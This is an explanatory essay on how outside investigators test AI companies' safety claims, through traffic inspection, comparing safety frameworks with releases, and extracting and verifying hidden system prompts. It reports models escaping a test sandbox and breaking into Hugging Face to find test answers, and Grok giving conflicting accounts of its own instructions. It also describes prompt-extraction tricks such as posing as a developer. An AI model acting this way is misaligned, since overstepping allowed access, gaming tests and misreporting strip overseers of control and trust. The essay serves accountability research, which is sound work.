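# Independent hobbyist investigation as a check on AI company safety claims

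## What outsiders can see and check in an AI product

Independent investigators check an AI company's claims about its product without the company's help. They work from material that any customer can get: the product's answers, the software on the customer's own machine, and the company's published documents. A case from March 2026 is fairly typical. Cursor, which sells an AI tool for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying in the announcement where the model came from. A developer who posts as Fynn routed the tool's network traffic through a monitoring program on a local machine and found an outgoing request in which the model identifier, the model's internal name, contained "kimi-k2p5". Kimi K2.5 is an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly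 built on a Chinese AI model*, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model.

An outside investigator is someone who examines an AI product without the company's commission, privileged access or a legal mandate. That leaves out the contractors whom companies hire to attack their models before release. It also leaves out the US and UK AI safety institutes, which tested a version of the o1 model before launch as OpenAI's partners, according to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024). (A system card is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.)

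"Hobbyist" is the usual word for investigators who do this unpaid, but it is a little misleading because many are salaried academics, journalists or engineers who take up a product their job never required them to look at. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) gathers 15 cases of users finding problems in algorithms, and several of those users were specialists who found the problem by accident. Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, began studying online advertising after a casual search linked her own name to an arrest record.

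### Users auditing algorithms before chatbots

Shen and colleagues use the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for people noticing, questioning and testing an algorithm's behaviour while using it. Formal outside audits also study an algorithm's behaviour. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) essentially defines them as querying an algorithm many times and inferring its hidden workings from its outputs.

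Twitter's image cropping is the best-documented case. In September 2020, a user named Madland posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and Twitter's automatic preview showed only Madland. He swapped the two sides of the picture and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. After someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, a tester swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter had said that it tested the cropper for bias before using it.

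Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) then ran the comparison at scale in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, drawing 10,000 random pairs of celebrity portraits for each of six comparisons among Black and white men and women. They found a small preference for white faces over Black ones and a larger preference for women over men. The cropper chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. This supported the users' complaint about race, though the effect depended on the set-up. When the algorithm scored each portrait alone instead of side by side, the preference among men switched to Black faces. One user's experiment, with 92 trials on a plain white background, had also favoured Black faces. The researchers found little support for another complaint, that the cropper focused on women's bodies, though they treated this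 result as preliminary. At most 3 crops in 100 missed the head, for men and women alike, usually because of something like a jersey number. Yee and colleagues advised dropping this kind of cropping anyway, partly because it gave users no say in how their own pictures appeared.

The attention a complaint attracts is a poor guide to whether it is true. Small-business owners accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of businesses that declined to buy advertising, but no one proved it in nearly 700 lawsuits. Guests on Booking.com found that giving the lowest mark in every category still produced a score of 2.5 out of 10. Any guest leaving a review could confirm this, but Shen and colleagues found that it drew little publicity.

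### The layers of a deployed product

A chatbot or coding tool consists of a trained model and the software around it, and the company can change any part without changing the product's name. Outsiders mostly have black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see weights, code or logs on the company's side. They can learn much more about some parts than others.

| Layer | What it is | What an outsider can learn |
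|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The numbers that the model acquired in training | Everything, if the company lets people download them; otherwise only guesses from behaviour |
| System prompt | Text the operator places before every conversation to steer the model | Usually hidden; some companies publish it, and investigators sometimes recover it |
| Router | Software that decides which model answers a given message | Sometimes a notice on the screen; otherwise hints in speed, style or ability |
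| Safety filters | Separate programs that screen prompts and answers | The refusal or warning, rarely the rule or threshold behind it |
| Client software | The part that runs on the user's own machine | Files, logs and network traffic, as far as the company has not locked or scrambled them |

The identifier Fynn found in the client's traffic was a label that Cursor had chosen. It pointed to the base model, but Fynn could not tell from it how much training Cursor had added. A Cursor vice-president later said that this training made up about three quarters of the total compute. Companies can also block this kind of access. Fynn says the previous Composer model had blocked such interception, and VentureBeat reports that Cursor quickly blocked it again.

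Outsiders can't see the weights of a closed model or much of what went into them. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. Querying the model, however extensively, is unlikely to reveal this information.

Routers and filters leave traces in the output, and sometimes the company discloses them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes GPT-5 as several models under one name, with smaller versions taking over once a user reaches a usage limit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 uses classifiers to check prompts for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a flagged prompt is either refused or sent to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, in which case the user sees a message saying so. Without such a message, an investigator has to guess whether a different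 model answered.

Refusals are especially hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) on the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the live product. Someone who tries the same prompts in ChatGPT is testing the model and classifiers together, and normally cannot tell which caused a refusal. OpenAI also trained Astra so that it can refuse more broadly when a user is flagged as high-risk. An investigator who sends a few hundred alarming prompts may therefore be flagged, and then report the product's treatment of flagged users as its treatment of everyone.

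Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in the chain can usually see only the parts it manages. Tests of a model alone miss how the other layers change its behaviour, and tests of the finished application may show that something happened but not which part caused it. Open weights only partly help, since the software around them can stay closed. Outside investigators nearly always test the finished application, so they will probably be better at showing that a product misbehaves than at explaining why. Their advantage is that they test what people use, while developers' own tests before release, as Neumann and Singh note, typically cover the uses the developers had in mind.

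### Direct safety claims and the claims beneath them

A safety claim is a company's public statement about a model's risks, tests, safeguards or rules of conduct. Outsiders can sometimes test a claim directly. If a company states that its chatbot refuses a certain kind of request, anyone can send such requests and count the refusals. More often, investigators check an assumption behind the claim, for example that the product runs the model the company tested, or that the test questions had not leaked into the training data.

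A system card reports on a model in a particular configuration, and its results carry over to customers only if they get the same weights, with similar instructions, safeguards and settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update, shows how much can vary under a single name. From 6 August, "GPT-5.6 Sol" meant a new version in ChatGPT and an older one, from July, in the coding product Codex. OpenAI measured capabilities at the highest reasoning effort but safety at the lowest, where it said most usage happens, so the published safety scores do not cover a paying customer who chooses a higher effort. On disallowed sexual content, the new model scored 0.914, against 0.970 for the model it replaced (higher is better). OpenAI pointed to an extra safeguard outside the model that is meant to keep such content from users. The scores do not include that safeguard, so the live product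 may well be safer on this point than its score suggests.

Companies often argue that results from one configuration hold for another, sometimes with good reason. Claude Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic assessed Mythos and inferred in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable's alignment would be similar. That seems fair for tendencies that come from the weights. Such inferences are less reliable for dangerous capabilities when one variant gets more computation per answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with extra parallel computation, but OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the difference could matter. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that OpenAI had published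 a system card for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking but not for GPT-5.4 Pro.

A careful reader can sometimes find a mismatch in the documents alone. OpenAI warned in the o1 system card that figures for the production model might "vary slightly" from the published ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the difference was much larger, and that most of the card's tests had not used the released o1.

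Many of the famous cases, including Composer 2, concern quality, provenance or privacy. They don't refute any claims about danger, and they bear on safety only indirectly. If a company serves a different model from the one it names, its published tests don't cover the model its customers use. How much that matters for safety depends on the replacement. Swapping in a well-tested model of similar ability might cheat customers without changing the risk much.

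### The procedure in five steps

Most outside checks go through the same steps, whatever the method.

1. Choose a checkable claim. It has to be specific enough that some possible observation would contradict it. The investigator should save a dated copy, because companies revise their documents. OpenAI logged six changes to the Astra card within four weeks of publishing it, one of them a correction to health scores after a misconfigured evaluation. Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's safeguards after release and rewrote the matching passages of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 System Card*.

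2. Collect observations. A useful record includes the exact input and output, the date, the type of account, the settings and the version of the client. Models vary their answers from run to run, so a single screenshot shows only that an answer was possible. Raw captures are worth keeping, since the company may close the view the next day.

3. Rule out innocent explanations. An update, a usage limit, a filter, the user's own saved preferences or plain chance can all look like deception. It helps to change one thing at a time, as the Twitter users did with the ties. The fine print matters too. The hacking results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* come from a special form of access called Daybreak Blue, so a customer who cannot reproduce them on an ordinary account has not caught OpenAI in anything.

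4. Have others repeat it, on different accounts and preferably with a different set-up. Ten people who copy the same flawed test will agree with one another. The cropping results moved with the background of the pictures, which nobody could have learned by rerunning the first test. For statistical tests, people also need to know how often the method would accuse an honest company.

5. Disclose the finding, with the data, the method and the remaining doubts, so that the company can answer and others can look for mistakes. Everyday audits tend to do this earlier. In the usual course that Shen and colleagues describe, users raise awareness first and test their hypotheses afterwards, in public. On Twitter that drew thousands of people into the discussion and produced the tie test within days. It is a riskier order when the accusation is that a company misled people about safety, because a correction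 may never reach everyone who saw the original post.

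## Comparing published safety promises with company conduct

Outside investigators can do some checks without access to the product, by comparing what a company promised with what it releases. Journalists and bloggers do this, as do watchdog groups such as the Midas Project, which Tyler Johnston founded. Its Watchtower website tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher gives the group's own account of its main cases and argues for stricter rules.

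Most of the promises are in safety frameworks, documents in which a company sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four joined later. The Midas Project (2025) checked the original sixteen in February 2025 and found that most, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

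### Turning a promise into a test

The first step is to save the page, preferably in a public archive, so that nobody has to trust the investigator's own copy. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, stores each version of a policy page with the time and a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the text does. On 21 July 2026 it recorded an edit to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework that only replaced one reference. The tracker covers 59 platforms and 9,467 provisions, according to ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory*, so a person still has to pick out the edits that matter.

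Next, the investigator lists each commitment's exact wording, date, trigger, required action and deadline, along with any exceptions. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI has to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, so an investigator who suspects weaker safeguards can look for the acknowledgement.

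The investigator then turns each commitment into a yes-or-no question they can answer with public evidence. In doing so, they can easily add something the company never promised, usually a deadline.

Google, for example, opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared this with promises Google had made at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and in Seoul. Google told them on 2 April that a card was "forthcoming". The next day, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a longer report in June.

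*Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, documents the case in a form worth copying. It quotes the commitments, gives a dated log of events and links to archived copies of two versions of the card. The 16 April version didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them. Anyone who read only the later version would have missed the original omission.

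PauseAI judged two Seoul commitments separately. It concluded that Google had violated the spirit of the first, which was to assess a model's risks before deploying it. It said Google had explicitly broken the second, which was to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, because Google had not answered reporters who asked. The first verdict is weaker, because Google said that it had tested the model before release, and publishing the model card late doesn't prove that the testing was late. The complaint fits the White House pledge better, since that pledge was about publishing reports, although the wording that Nolan and Kahn quote contains no deadline.

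In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter about the case. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). The reply came five months after the release and answered part of the question. Google also told *Time* that it had shared the model with the institute only after release, so the institute's work could not have informed the decision to launch.

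Edits and deletions need the same care. OpenAI publicly listed the changes in its 2025 framework, including the removal of persuasion from the risks the framework covers. In March 2025, the Midas Project noticed that a list of Anthropic's 2023 White House commitments had disappeared from the company's website. Anthropic had not announced the change, but replied that it still stood by the commitments. A missing page is a good reason to ask whether a promise still holds, but it doesn't show that the company has withdrawn it.

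### A worked example: GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore California law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the state's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, major AI companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not mislead the public about whether they do. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

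The commitment is in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which lists the risks and required safeguards for each kind of danger at two levels, "High" and the more severe "Critical". For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, the required safeguards include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model works against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging research. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

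| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat the model as High in cybersecurity? | OpenAI calls it the first launch treated this way, as a precaution | Yes |
| Did OpenAI use it internally on a large scale? | OpenAI describes a "large-scale monitoring system" for its internal Codex usage | Probably |
| Were misalignment safeguards of the required standard in place? | OpenAI concedes that its monitoring, which does not run in real time, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment | Apparently not |
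| Did the requirement apply only to models with long-range autonomy? | The condition is in the column on risks and missing from the column on safeguards | Disputed |

The dispute is about the last row. Long-range autonomy is the ability to take a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A spokesperson said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance", as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. Gallagher writes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven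 Adler reached the same conclusion.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, which uses the words "in conjunction with" when explaining why a model with strong hacking skills might get around internal controls. The framework also lists a model's lack of autonomy as one possible argument that it is safe from misalignment. But OpenAI would then have had to show that the model lacked autonomy, and it wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on proxies. The card also contains evidence for autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. This falls short of OpenAI's definition, since the center's staff may have been directing the work, but it makes a confident denial harder to accept.

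OpenAI probably did not do what its published wording required, though it may sincerely have meant something narrower. It disclosed the narrower meaning with the release, though it could have revised the framework beforehand. Documents alone can't settle whether this broke SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

### Dates and numbers that companies set themselves

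Disputes of this kind are rarer when the promise contains a date or a number. xAI published an eight-page draft framework in February 2025 and said it would publish the final version by 10 May. It missed that deadline, as the Midas Project pointed out and Çelebi reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (2025). The fuller version came in August. Gallagher calls it six months late, but it came about six months after the draft and three months after the May deadline.

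The August version contained an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI said the rule did not cover a model built for coding. An investigator would want to know whether the August text included that exception or xAI thought of it afterwards. Gallagher objects that loss of control is, if anything, a bigger worry in models that act on their own, as coding models do.

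xAI has since revised the document at least twice, in a version that xAI (2025) dated 30 December and another that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. An investigator has to compare each release with the version in force on that day.

Companies can also avoid a reporting promise by arguing that it does not cover a particular model. In 2025, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI published a system card for its Deep Research product, but only weeks after release. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025).

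### Cases from the second half of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, and reportedly worked on their own for days. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Johnston said this was clearly long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. That is a fair question about the July models, but their behavior is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model that may well have lacked long-range autonomy.

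The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI had passed its Critical threshold, at which it had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that, on a plain reading, the July models had done this, but he admitted that "of all severity levels" left room for doubt because the attack might not have involved the most severe kind of flaw. The other way is to carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Any dispute over this second criterion would be about what counts as "novel" and "hardened".

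OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question at the time. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI stated that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It could not rule out Critical for Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the attack. The paper did not mention the unreleased model that took part.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while some Astra training continued under stricter security. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. In February it had described monitoring all internal Codex usage "using standard scaffolds", the usual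 software through which the model works. The two statements are compatible. A careful reader in February could have noticed the qualifier, but could not have known how much it excluded.

In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, which Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the group said it had not done so for the Astra models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This allegation should be easier to judge than the one in February, because it depends mainly on whether a document exists and covers what OpenAI promised.

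California's attorney general announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued OpenAI. The department's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It presents the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, not as a ruling on the Midas Project's reading of the framework. But the state can demand internal records, which might settle questions that outside readers had to leave open.

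### What only insiders could show

Hobbyists who read only public documents can miss restrictions that a company keeps private. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. The reporting relied on former employees and documents they held. An outsider could have noticed that former staff said little in public, or that OpenAI had not published its whistleblowing policy, but neither observation would have revealed the clause. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI published the full policy only after the press had exposed the restrictions, and no other company assessed had published its own.

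In the other case, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to that share. An outsider could have recorded the promise and asked OpenAI for yearly figures. If OpenAI hadn't replied, that would have proved little, because it had set no share for the first year and could have said the rest would come later.

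The law only partly fills this gap. SB 53 requires companies to report certain critical safety incidents to the state but not to the public, and the requirement did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. At that point, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Comparing companies by their number of public incidents would therefore make the more open ones look worse.

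### Promises too vague to break

The main weakness of this method is that a company can't break a promise that is vague enough. Google commits in its safety framework to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an update of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations, Google first replied that those for Gemini 3 Pro applied, since Deep Think ran on that model. It later added that further evaluations had confirmed the model's safety before release.

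Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. If Google did run the further evaluations, which nobody outside the company can check, it may have kept the promise as Gallagher quotes it, because that wording requires evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them.

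Critics can also record how vague a promise is by noting whether it names a measurable trigger, a definite action, a date and someone other than the company to judge the result. xAI's MASK rule does well on the first two. The Seoul pledge to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" does badly on all four. A low score shows readers how little a company has committed to, even if it may have broken no promises.

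Such notes are most useful when written before there is a dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, summarised the cybersecurity rule ten months before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the post, High ability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The post did not mention autonomy as a condition, and its author had no release to attack or defend, which supports the Midas Project's reading. The word "probably" also slightly supports OpenAI's claim of ambiguity.

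Scores are also less informative than the individual answers behind them, because they depend on what the scorer values. The Future of Life Institute gave the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades in 2025, but noted that it graded companies on norms, such as self-governance, that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI.

### Whether scrutiny leads companies to promise less

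If critics compare every release with every promise, companies have a reason to promise less. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute had found by July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger levels.

Anthropic's retreat is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, until version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, pointed to competitors "blazing ahead". Neither man mentions outside critics in the explanations Gallagher quotes.

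There is better evidence that legal liability has this effect. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding measures. The scaling policy stayed voluntary. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, so hostility to regulation is an unlikely motive. The simpler explanation is that any company will be careful about what it puts in a document that a state can enforce. Outside readers add to that pressure because they are the ones likely to spot a breach, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the law or competition.

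Scrutiny has also led companies to disclose more, as with OpenAI's whistleblowing policy and Google's confirmation that the UK institute had tested Gemini 2.5. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked in August 2026 for SB 53 to go further, after lobbying against the bill the year before. An expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead over its competitors. None of these cases involved a new promise to stop work if a model proved too dangerous, the kind of promise companies have been withdrawing.

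## Recovering hidden instructions and confirming they are real

Published documents contain only some of the rules a chatbot runs on. Others are in its system prompt, which users have been getting chatbots to print since at least February 2023. This is often easy, but confirming that the printed text is the real prompt is harder, because a model can make one up.

### Why a model can repeat its prompt or invent one

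A language model predicts how a text continues. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) explains that during a chat, the model processes the whole conversation as a single document. The hidden instructions are at the top of that document. Users don't see them on the screen, but the model can copy them out like anything else in the conversation. Many companies add a line telling the model to keep these instructions secret, but models don't follow every instruction reliably.

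Published and leaked system prompts are common online, so a model's training data probably includes enough of them for it to write a convincing fake. Richard Weiss, who extracts prompts from newly released models, wrote in late 2025 that he was used to Claude models making up sections at the start of their system prompts. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about system prompts, quotes him in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025).

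A model that can search the web may also find a genuine prompt that belongs to a different product. In July 2025 a user extracted a prompt from Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of xAI's chatbot. Willison pointed out that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt in a search, and that nobody outside xAI could tell whether it had.

### Checking the recovered text

Hobbyists usually start by repeating the extraction in fresh sessions. Models generate text partly at random, so an invented prompt tends to vary between attempts, while a copied one stays nearly the same. If a model inventing a prompt picked the same next token (a word or piece of a word) 99% of the time, two 1,000-token versions would match completely about once in 23,000 attempts. This reasoning doesn't apply if the model is set to always pick the most likely token. Repetition also shows only that the text is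 stable, and the model may have memorised a leaked prompt from an older version.

Using other accounts and differently worded requests also helps. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison tried several approaches and got the same prompt each time. The request shouldn't contain any text the investigator hopes to confirm, since the model may repeat it. Some differences between accounts are genuine. For example, Claude's app inserts notes about the individual user.

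If the company publishes part of the prompt, investigators can compare it with the version they recovered. *Claude System Prompt Extraction*, a set of slides from early 2026, does this for three Claude models. The behavioural guidelines extracted from Claude Opus 4.6 on 6 February closely matched the text Anthropic had published the day before. The model is very unlikely to have learned the new text in training, though it could have found it through a web search. The recovered prompt also had long sections on tools and files that Anthropic doesn't publish. The match makes those sections more believable but doesn't confirm them. The better evidence for them is that all three models produced the same overall structure.

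Finally, the product's behavior should match the recovered instruction. A match with an instruction to be helpful is weak evidence, so this test works best with peculiar instructions or with facts that the model could not have learned in training. In August 2026, for example, the prompt for Claude Opus 5 included a notice that Anthropic had suspended two other models in June because of US export controls. Opus 5's training data ended before the suspension, so if the model can describe it with web search turned off, the information must have come from its input. For rules of conduct, it helps to run the same model without the instruction, where the company allows that, to see whether it behaves the same way.

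### Bing's "Sydney" prompt

Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to print its instructions, which included its codename, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing that name. Willison (2023) quotes another line that described the rules as "confidential and permanent".

A day later Marvin von Hagen, also a student, obtained the same list by posing as a developer at OpenAI. Because he used a different approach, the model was unlikely to have invented the text in response to Liu's wording. Liu's original request had stopped working by the Friday, but he soon found another that worked. On 14 February Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the prompt was genuine and called it part of "an evolving list of controls".

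The instructions were mostly harmless. Several told the chatbot to respect copyright and to decline jokes that could hurt a group of people.

### Grok's instructions in February and May 2025

The next well-known case involved an instruction that served the interests of xAI's owner. In February 2025, a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots showing an instruction in Grok 3's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Other users pointed out the same line, which was easy to check because xAI did not try to hide its prompts.

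Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Outsiders could verify that the line existed and that xAI had removed it, but they had only xAI's word for who was responsible.

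Removing the line did not bring back Grok's earlier answers. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that in April tests, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might be using other controls, such as further training. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about these. A prompt with no such instructions is therefore weak evidence that a company isn't steering its model.

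In May, Grok's behaviour became public before any prompt did. On 14 May it began answering unrelated questions on X with long passages about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. It did so in response to a picture of a dog and a question about a baseball player. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, first documented the pattern, and Gizmodo and CNBC independently confirmed it.

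Grok gave conflicting explanations. Its first responses cited an instruction from its creators, as Nolan and Smith (2025) reported in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*. Later responses denied this and cited a fault in its training data.

xAI's statement on 16 May was closer to the first explanation. Someone had changed the prompt early on 14 May without authorisation, and the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted by IT-Online. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever did it had got around the company's review process. xAI promised extra checks, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

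The wording of the May instruction is less certain than that of the February one, because the version that circulated came from Grok. That version reportedly told the chatbot to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. On 15 May Grok also questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, and xAI attributed the answer to the same unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The answer fits the circulated wording and gives it some support, though many other wordings could have had the same effect.

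### The hidden prompt in GPT-5's API

Developers who use a model through its API, the interface for other software, write their own system prompt and might assume that nothing precedes it. In August 2025 Willison found a sign that OpenAI was adding its own text. He asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, and it answered correctly. A model can't learn today's date in training, so some hidden text must have supplied it. GPT-5 still gave the date after he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, so the hidden text was separate from the developer's prompt.

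Another user, Tommy Hughes, recovered what looked like a large part of this text. It included the date, a default "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, and a line reading "Juice: 64". Willison could not reproduce the extraction, but he found similar wording in earlier leaks from ChatGPT. When he asked GPT-5 for its oververbosity setting, it answered about 3 out of 10. His question included the word "oververbosity" but not the number, so the answer is decent evidence for that line, although 3 would also be a fair guess for a model that gives concise answers.

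Willison suspected that Hughes's text was accurate. The date test is much stronger than the rest of the evidence, and none of his tests checked the "Juice" line. Outside investigators' API tests may include instructions they didn't write and can't read.

### The character document trained into Claude

Weiss was extracting the prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 on its release day in November 2025 when the model produced a section called "soul_overview". He knew the model might have invented it, so he regenerated the response ten times. The only difference he saw was one missing remark in brackets. He then recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens on the values and character Anthropic wanted the model to have. Anthropic appeared to have used the document in training, not in the prompt.

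Recovering a training document is more surprising than recovering a prompt, because the model has to recall the document from memory, whereas it can copy a prompt from its input. Ten matching samples are good evidence that the model has memorised something, but they can't reveal an error it makes every time or show what the company used the document for.

Willison held off writing about the document until Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed on 2 December that it was real and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said that such extractions "aren't always completely accurate" but that most were faithful to the original. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it ran to more than 35,000 tokens. Anthropic had still been revising the text in December, so we can't infer from the difference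 in length how much Weiss's copy had missed.

### Auditing 88 prompts at once

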